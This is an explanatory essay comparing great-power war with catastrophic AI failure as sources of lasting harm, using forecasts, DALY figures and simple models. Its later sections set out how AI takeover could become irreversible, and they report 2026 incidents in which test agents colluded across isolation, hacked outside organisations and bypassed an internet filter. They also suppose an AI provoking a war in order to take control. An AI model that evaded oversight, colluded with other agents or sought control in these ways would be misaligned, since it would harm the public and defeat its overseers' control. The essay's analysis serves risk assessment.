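Tension between countries can damage cooperation on shared dangers. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two examples from 2022. China left climate talks with the United States in a dispute over Taiwan, and Russian diplomats reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons after Russia invaded Ukraine. The climate talks resumed within months, but China and the United States were not at war. Governments at war would be much less likely to let an enemy inspect their AI projects.

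History is less clear about what happens after the danger has passed. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened both governments into setting up a direct line between their leaders, and a year later they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In these cases, the near miss led to more agreement than the Second World War did. Two cases prove very little, but a narrow escape might be enough to persuade leaders to agree on limits.

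Few plants can make the best chips, so inspectors enforcing a postwar treaty on AI could count the chips those plants produced and check where they went. Governments that had lost the plants might agree to rebuild them under inspection. But they would also have learned how dangerous it is to depend on Taiwan for chips, and many would want their own plants, each of which would make the treaty harder to enforce.

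Clare also sees ways tension could reduce risk. Countries might develop better defences, and governments in a divided world might not all make the same mistake. He is very uncertain about the overall effect, so he left international tension out of his numerical model.

### War as a risk factor

In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord measures great-power war as a risk factor by how much the total chance of an existential catastrophe would fall if such wars were ruled out for the next century. He guesses that it would fall by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total chance at one in six, so the reduction would be about 1.7 percentage points. Most of that is risk from things other than the fighting itself.

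Clare instead models each route from war to catastrophe separately. He puts the chance of a serious war between great powers by 2100 at about 35 percent and the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at 1 to 2 percent. More than 99 percent of the risk in his model comes from new weapons technology, which includes biological and other weapons as well as AI. If such weapons are invented, he thinks there is a 5 to 30 percent chance that a country uses them without a great-power war, and a 30 to 70 percent chance with one. He also thinks their use is more likely to be catastrophic during a war (0.5 to 25 percent, compared with 0.1 to 15 percent). At the midpoints of these ranges, a war makes such a catastrophe about five times as likely.

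This model can't show whether a war would make AI safer by delaying it. Clare uses a single probability, above 50 percent, that someone invents the weapons, and does not say how a war would change it. He also says that several academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model, partly because it leaves out feedback between new technology and tension. He later estimated for 80,000 Hours a 0.05 to 2 percent chance that war seriously damages the long-term future this century. That estimate explicitly excludes the possibility that worse coordination makes an AI catastrophe more likely.

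A simple formula isolates the effect on AI:

*change in AI risk = chance of war × (chance of AI catastrophe after a war − chance without one)*

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war is 20 percent and the chance of an AI catastrophe without a war is 10 percent. The first figure is close to the 17 percent that forecasters gave in June 2023 for a war between the United States and China before 2035. The second matches Ord's estimate for AI this century, which combines a 50 percent chance that someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity with a 20 percent chance that humans then lose control of their future.

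Suppose the chance of a major war is 20%. If a war would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 13 percent, the possibility of war adds 20% × 3 = 0.6 percentage points of risk, which makes war a risk factor for AI catastrophe. If a war would instead lower that chance to 8 percent, the possibility of war removes 20% × 2 = 0.4 points. War would then be what the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls a *security factor*, something that makes a catastrophe less likely.

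Nobody has data that would show whether 13 or 8 percent is nearer the truth. Both could even be right for different wars. If some wars raise the chance to 13 percent and the rest lower it to 8, war adds risk on average as long as more than 40 percent of wars are of the harmful kind. The dispute is therefore about whether the effect is positive or negative, and more precise estimates of how likely war is cannot settle it. (The formula also counts only AI catastrophes. A war that lowered this risk by 0.4 points could still kill billions of people.)

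### Could a delay help safety research?

A delay in AI development could plausibly help, because developers may be making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it. If a war cut off the supply of new chips for ten years, researchers could spend that time studying existing models, designing better tests and learning to work out a model's aims from its internal numbers. Some of this work needs much less computing power than training the next model. Voters and officials would also have longer to understand the technology. A war might therefore not make AI more dangerous in every case, though that is no reason to want one.

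One reply is that extra years help only if there are people to use them:

*safety work before advanced AI arrives = years available × number of researchers*

Suppose that in peacetime 1,000 researchers would have ten years to work on risks from advanced AI, for a total of 10,000 years of work. If a war doubles the time but leaves only 400 of them able to continue, they do 8,000 years of work. These figures are invented, but the field is small. 80,000 Hours once estimated that only about 400 people worldwide worked on existential risks from advanced AI. The number has probably grown, but many of these people still work in a few large cities.

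A war would also kill people who make AI more capable. If it slowed their work and safety research equally, advanced AI would arrive later with the same problems unsolved. The delay would help only if the war slowed AI development more than safety research. The loss of chip plants might do that, but losing universities, electricity and public order would probably stop both.

Development might also resume under worse conditions. Governments that had just fought each other would trust one another less, and the organisations that had set common standards might be gone. Poor and damaged countries would want AI to replace lost workers, so they might accept more risk. If researchers had meanwhile learned to get far more from each chip, capabilities could jump when chip plants reopened, leaving less time to notice problems than a gradual rise would.

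A smaller war might not delay AI at all. Clare first assumed that the most important decisions about technology would wait while civilisation recovered. Michael Aird objected in a comment on Clare's post that much could happen during a century of recovery, and that a shaken society would handle it worse. Clare agreed that the assumption was questionable.

A war would be most likely to delay AI development usefully if it were limited, stopping Taiwan's chip plants but sparing most researchers, universities and governments. Even then, the main AI powers would have data centres full of working chips and new reasons to fear each other. They might use those chips for secret military projects and leave safety researchers with little computing power. The delay would help only if governments restrained those projects or gave safety research enough people and chips to catch up.

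## How does a major war compare with a catastrophic AI failure as a source of lasting harm?

A catastrophic AI failure is probably the greater threat to the long-run future, because AI systems that had taken control from humans could prevent them from ever regaining it. A major war is much better understood and may be more likely to kill a billion people this century. An AI failure here means that AI systems cause mass death or take control by acting against the intentions of the people who built or run them. Published figures often combine this risk with the risk of people deliberately using AI to do harm.

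| | Large nuclear war | Catastrophic AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance this century | A few percent in most forecasts | Forecasts run from about 0.1 to 20 percent or more |
| Deaths | Over five billion in the worst famine simulation | Anywhere from nobody to everybody |
| Chance of recovery | Good, though it could be slow | Poor if the systems stay in control |
| Who steers afterwards | Survivors, or a victorious state | The AI systems, or survivors if the systems break down |
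| Evidence | Two bombed cities, recorded false alarms, climate and crop models | Experiments, a few incidents, and argument |

### What the Lancet Commission counted

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of specialists convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*, published its report in October 2026. The commission lists 17 threats and judges that two could cause human extinction before 2100: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission's co-chair Natalia Kanem called the risk of extinction from these two "non-zero". That is a very weak claim, because it would be true even if the risk were one in a trillion.

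The commission measures harm in *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. Correio do Estado's *Especialistas identificam 17 ameaças catastróficas à saúde humana* reports that preventive action could avert 9.35 billion DALYs and 133 million deaths from nuclear conflict by 2100, and 10.4 billion DALYs from malicious AI. COVID-19 caused the loss of about 500 million DALYs, so each of these DALY totals is roughly 20 times as large. The total for obesity is higher still, at 23.1 billion.

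*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission modelled a best and a worst plausible future for each threat from 2025 to 2100, and calculated each threat's total as the difference between the two. For threats with plenty of historical data, it used an existing system that forecasts disease in 204 countries and territories, according to Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026). Nobody has such data on nuclear famine or hostile AI. To judge the chance of extinction, the commission relied on experts and on *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

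Both totals are too small to be the toll of an actual extinction. If 8.2 billion people each lost about 40 healthy years, the total would be 328 billion DALYs, more than 30 times either figure. The totals therefore look like averages that account for the low probability of the worst cases. In the forecasts the commission used, AI specialists put the chance of extinction at 3 percent, and 3 percent of 328 billion is 9.8 billion, close to the commission's figure for AI. The commission may have calculated its figure differently, so the match could be a coincidence. If the commission did use this method, the superforecasters' lower estimate of 0.4 percent would have produced only 1.3 billion.

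"Malicious use" is also a misleading name for what the AI figure covers. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the commission's list of dangers, which includes AI-designed biological weapons, autonomous nuclear weapons, and ransomware aimed at hospitals and banks, and ends with loss of control, in which AI systems work towards disempowering or eliminating humans. A terrorist who designs a virus with AI might kill millions, but the survivors would not face an AI opponent. The figure combines cases like this with cases in which survivors would face one.

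The nuclear figure has a similar problem, because the commission counts AI deployment of nuclear weapons among the ways a nuclear war could begin. It lists conventional war separately, so neither total includes a great-power war fought with drones and without nuclear weapons. The 11 percent gap between 9.35 and 10.4 billion is therefore not evidence that either war or AI failure is worse. Infobae reports that the commission warns against treating its figures as a ranking.

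The largest omission is the harm after 2100, when the count ends. If everyone died in 2099, the total would include about one lost year per person and none of the years lost in later centuries. The measure also leaves out people who are never born, so fewer births count as less harm, and after extinction the measured burden of disease would eventually fall to zero. Dockrill notes that better education lowers the projected burden partly by slowing population growth.

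DALYs would also miss a loss of control that left people healthy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines *permanent human disempowerment* as the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over civilisation's future, along with any realistic way to restore it. This could happen while people stayed alive and prosperous, and it might still be the most lasting harm on the commission's list.

### How likely each one is

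The superforecasters' estimates come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts exchanged arguments for months and estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. The median superforecaster gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity, and AI a 2 percent chance. The experts' figures were 8 percent for nuclear weapons and 12 percent for AI.

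Both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. The superforecasters put the probability at 0.4 percent for AI and 0.07 percent for nuclear war, while the experts put it at 3 percent and 0.55 percent. Dividing these figures by each group's estimates for mass death gives a rough chance that a catastrophe of each kind would end in extinction. For a nuclear catastrophe, that chance is about 2 percent using the superforecasters' figures and 7 percent using the experts', compared with nearly 20 percent and 25 percent for an AI catastrophe. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any individual forecaster's view.

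The tournament's AI forecasts are now dated. Its superforecasters gave about a 2 percent chance, and its experts about 9 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. This weakens the case for trusting the 0.4 percent estimate of extinction risk on the basis of its forecasters' reputation, although people who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction.

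Later surveys asked about war and AI separately. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment because of AI, and 10 percent when the question stressed humans' inability to control AI. The same year, the Forecasting Research Institute had a group of people worried about AI debate a group of sceptics for weeks. The worried group's estimate ended near 20 percent and the sceptics' near 0.1 percent. In the institute's 2024 survey on nuclear risk, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent.

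Some people inside AI companies give much higher estimates. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes far milder than extinction. They know the technology well, but people who chose to work on its dangers were probably already more worried than most.

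| Source | Year | Question | Method | War | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | One philosopher's judgement | 0.1% (nuclear) | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median after debate | 0.07% (nuclear) | 0.4% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median after debate | 0.55% (nuclear) | 3% |
| 80,000 Hours | 2023 | Serious damage to the long-term future this century | One researcher's judgement | 0.05–2% (great powers) | – |
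| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Survey median | – | 5–10% |
| Sceptical and worried groups | 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Medians after debate | – | 0.1% and 20% |
| Nuclear experts and superforecasters | 2024 | Over ten million nuclear deaths by 2045 | Survey medians | 5% and 1% | – |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Everyone dead within ten years | Personal estimate | – | Over 10% |

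People who estimated the chance of extinction or existential catastrophe from both dangers rated AI higher, by a factor of between five and six in the tournament and a hundred in Ord's book. They agree far more on this order than on the size of the risk. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them had read the same arguments. The 80,000 Hours range for war includes new weapons as well as nuclear ones, so it covers more than the other war figures, but it leaves out any effect a war would have on AI.

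### Grilo's much lower estimate for nuclear war

Vasco Grilo thinks even the low estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction are far too high. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, he puts the near-term risk at about 6 in a trillion per year. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 over a century is about 1 in 100,000 per year, more than a million times higher, though Ord also counts a permanent collapse with survivors. Grilo concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should work on AI, and that donors should judge efforts to prevent nuclear war like any other way of saving lives.

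Grilo reasons that the chance of a war causing human extinction is tiny because it is the product of several small chances. The war has to begin and grow very large, its fires have to put a great deal of soot into the stratosphere, and the famine has to kill everyone. The evidence on survival supports the general direction of this argument, since some food would still grow near the equator and on the southern coasts even in the worst simulations.

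Grilo's exact figure is much harder to defend. If there is one chance in a million that this kind of model is badly wrong and Ord's rate is right, that possibility alone adds a yearly risk of 10 in a trillion, which is more than Grilo's total estimate. Nobody understands burning cities, famine and the behaviour of survivors well enough to be 99.9999 percent sure of a model of all three.

Critics also object that Grilo's number covers too little, because a war could release biological weapons as well. Denkenberger's concern that worse values could be locked in after a war also remains, since that could happen without extinction. Grilo makes a good case that nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone, but this doesn't rule out most of the ways a war could cause lasting harm.

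### Why an AI takeover could be harder to reverse

Survivors of a nuclear war would not necessarily face an adversary working to keep them poor and powerless. The attackers would have used their warheads, the soot would clear within about a decade, and the fallout would decay. If a community failed to rebuild its mills or power station, it or its descendants could try again. If survivors had a 10 percent chance of rebuilding in each century, they would have a 99.5 percent chance of doing so within 5,000 years, provided nothing else wiped them out first.

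AI systems that had taken control could act against every attempt. This argument depends on several conditions:

- The systems can run power stations, chip plants and repair shops without human help.
- They have aims that a human recovery would threaten, for instance because people might switch them off or compete with them for land and electricity.
- They can detect and defeat any serious attempt to remove them.
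- They last, because they can copy themselves and do not grow old.

If all of these hold, time no longer helps the survivors. Suppose their chance of regaining control is 10 percent in the first century and halves each century after that as the systems grow stronger. Their chance of ever succeeding is then only about 19 percent.

An AI takeover might also happen without a disaster to recover from. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gradual route in which people hand over more and more important decisions, come to depend on the systems, and eventually have no realistic way to take the decisions back. The paper stresses that delegation alone does not lead to this outcome. People can still change course if they keep the right to replace the systems and have institutions able to use that right.

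### Objections to the asymmetry

An AI system that killed most people soon would probably destroy itself. The AI of 2026 depends on miners, electricians, lorry drivers and a handful of chip plants. Without them, its data centres would stop within days or weeks. Even if the electricity stayed on, they would stop within a few years as their chips failed. The survivors would then have no more of an opponent than the survivors of a nuclear war. This argument is strong for the next few years but gets weaker as robots take over more work. Dependence on people also gives a system that could plan ahead a reason to wait, or to keep people alive and working.

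A war can also leave survivors with a lasting opponent, because a victor with a loyal automated army could keep the people it defeated from recovering. It could use many of the same tools as an AI system that ruled on its own behalf. The two catastrophes would then differ mainly in whether the machines still obeyed a human. A human ruler might be easier to bargain with than an AI, but might also be crueller.

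Control by AI might not destroy most of the future's value. The systems could make the major decisions but leave people comfortable and free in their daily lives. Some philosophers think AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, so a future they ran could be worth something even without people. Others think a future full of machines would be worth nothing. Nobody knows what aims a system would have after escaping control, so this objection is a reason for uncertainty more than for reassurance.

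A society that recovered from a war would also still face the danger of an AI failure, because once it regained modern industry it would eventually be able to build advanced AI. If the chance of losing control at that point were 10 percent, even a certain recovery would leave only a 90 percent chance of the future the survivors hoped for. But a world without a war faces the same danger, so this counts against war only if the survivors would handle AI worse.

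A slow loss of control to AI leaves more time to act than a nuclear exchange, in which missiles arrive within half an hour. Voters or governments could notice over several years that they were losing influence, and reverse course. That makes a gradual AI failure easier to prevent, provided people notice while they can still reverse it.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula combines the main points of the comparison:

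*expected loss = chance of the event × chance of no recovery × share of future value lost*

The numbers in this comparison are invented. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance this century of a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity. If it happens, there is a 2 percent chance that people never recover. In that case 95 percent of the future's value is lost, and the remaining 5 percent is the value of a few surviving farming villages. For AI, suppose the chance of a catastrophic failure is 5 percent. If it happens, there is a 60 percent chance that people never regain control, and in that case 80 percent of the future's value is lost.

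*war: 10% × 2% × 95% = 0.19%*

*AI: 5% × 60% × 80% = 2.4%*

The expected loss from AI is nearly 13 times larger, even though the war is twice as likely. In the next table, only one input changes at a time.

| Change | War | AI | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 2.4% | AI, 13 times |
| Chance of war rises from 10% to 30% | 0.57% | 2.4% | AI, 4 times |
| Chance of no recovery from war rises from 2% to 30% | 2.85% | 2.4% | War, slightly |
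| Chance of AI failure falls from 5% to 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.05% | War, 4 times |
| Chance of no recovery from AI failure falls from 60% to 5% | 0.19% | 0.20% | About equal |
| Share lost to AI falls from 80% to 10% | 0.19% | 0.30% | AI, 1.6 times |

AI comes out as the larger source of lasting harm because the chance of no recovery is 30 times higher for AI than for war, while the other two inputs differ by a factor of two or less. Anyone who rejects that difference because they think people would nearly always regain control should regard the two dangers as about equal on these numbers. The chance of an AI failure affects the result just as much, and people disagree about it more. If the sceptics' estimate of 0.1 percent is used for that chance and nothing else changes, war becomes the larger source.

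The formula treats every recovery as complete, which is generous to war. If *W* is the share of value lost when people recover into a worse world, it becomes:

*expected loss = chance of the event × [chance of no recovery × share lost + chance of recovery × W]*

A *W* of 2 percent doubles the expected loss from war, from 0.19 to 0.39 percent, because recovery is by far the most likely outcome. It barely changes the expected loss from AI. The two losses would be equal only if *W* were about 28 percent for both, which would mean a very large and lasting decline in values or institutions. Small effects on how people recover could therefore add as much expected harm as the whole risk of permanent collapse, though nobody has measured these effects.

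### If every century is dangerous

The calculation counts losses as shares of the future, so it gives the same answer whether humanity would otherwise last a thousand years or a billion. Thorstad's objection in *High risk, low reward* is that high estimates of risk imply a short future. If humanity faces the same chance *r* of extinction in every century, then:

*expected number of further centuries = (1 − r) / r*

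If the risk of existential catastrophe were 0.1 percent in every century, humanity could expect to survive another 999 centuries on average. If it were 1 in 6, Ord's figure for all existential catastrophes in the next hundred years, the average would be only five. Thorstad also shows that removing this century's risk completely would then be worth only one extra century, if each century is about as good as the last. The higher someone thinks the risk is in every century, the shorter the future they should expect, and the less reason that future gives them to place astronomical value on survival.

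This changes the comparison because temporary harm takes up a larger share of a short future. Suppose people who recover from either catastrophe still lose the equivalent of one whole century, which is 20 percent of a five-century future. With the inputs above, the expected loss rises from 0.19 to 2.15 percent for war and from 2.4 to 2.8 percent for AI, so the loss from AI falls from nearly 13 times the loss from war to 1.3 times. In a future of 999 centuries, one lost century makes little difference, and the expected loss from AI stays about 12 times as large.

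People who expect humanity to have a long future reply that the danger may be temporary. They argue that we are living through a "time of perils" and that the risk will fall sharply once humanity has spread beyond Earth or learned to control advanced AI. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect the risk to fall so far and stay so low. Without such a reason, people who think AI carries a 10 percent risk this century can't treat humanity's survival as worth billions of future years. If Thorstad is right, either catastrophe would still be just as terrible for the people who live through it, but the comparison would depend more on deaths in this century, and nuclear war could cause billions of those.

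### Nuclear close calls and escaped AI agents

Common Dreams quotes the commission's count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. That is about one close call every three years, and none of them led to a nuclear war. If each had the same chance *c* of doing so, independently of the others, then:

*chance of getting through all 21 = (1 − c)²¹*

If the chance that a close call leads to war, *c*, is 1 percent, the chance of escaping war all 21 times is 81 percent. That chance falls to about 5 percent if *c* is 13 percent, so the record is good evidence that a typical close call was less dangerous than that. The record doesn't show whether the danger was 1 percent or 0.01 percent, because 21 escapes would be unsurprising either way. The difference is large, because at 1 percent each, another century of close calls at the same rate would carry a 28 percent chance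 of war. Governments also keep many close calls secret, so the true number may be higher.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

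Other companies and later tests had similar problems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes break-ins dating back to April, during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot.

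These incidents resemble the nuclear accidents more than the close calls, because the failures happened, though on a small scale. They are good evidence that developers can lose track of what their agents are doing and that agents can cooperate in ways nobody authorised, but weak evidence of a coming takeover. METR concluded that the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the steps from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe and argues that each needs its own evidence. The 2026 incidents provide some evidence for the early steps, where safeguards fail and outsiders suffer harm, but none that every later attempt to intervene or recover would fail.

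Neither the nuclear record nor the AI record gives a reliable probability of catastrophe. The nuclear record is more useful because it covers six decades with weapons whose basic effects barely changed, so past false alarms still help in judging new ones. AI systems change within months, so an agent from July 2026 is a poor guide to one from 2030, which could be far more capable or far better controlled. The nuclear record also includes many moments when people stopped a disaster, such as Petrov's decision in 1983, while no one has yet had to stop an AI system that was trying to take over a country.

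### When one catastrophe causes the other

An AI failure could start a nuclear war without any system seeking power. Warning software might misclassify a satellite launch as an attack, and a president might believe the warning and order a strike in response. The survivors would face cold, hunger and fallout, but no AI opponent. This would count as a nuclear war when judging lasting harm, even though an AI failure had caused it.

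An AI system that sought control might provoke a war so that the armies able to stop it destroyed each other. This would be risky, since the missiles could also hit the data centres and power stations it depends on. Some people would most likely survive even if every warhead were fired, so the system would need machines that still worked after the war to keep power over the survivors. If it had them, the war would be only one stage of a takeover, and the chance of recovery would be much closer to the calculation's figure for an AI catastrophe than to its figure for a war.

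Governments might also start a war to stop an AI failure. Suppose a system escaped its developers' control and copied itself into data centres in three countries. If one government asked the other two to shut theirs down and they refused, it might bomb those data centres. The bombing could start a nuclear war, whether or not it destroyed every copy. Even a government that was right about the danger would have trouble proving it within hours to a rival that suspected an ordinary attack.

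Adding separate estimates for war and AI counts all these cases twice. If the chance of a nuclear war is 10 percent, the chance of an AI failure is 5 percent, and one percentage point of each is the same event, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14 percent, not 15. The overlap also affects the value of prevention, because one measure can reduce both risks. Keeping AI out of launch decisions reduces the risk of war and removes one way an uncontrolled system could do enormous damage. A tested emergency line between governments could help them deal with a false missile alarm or agree to shut down a system that had escaped in several countries at once.
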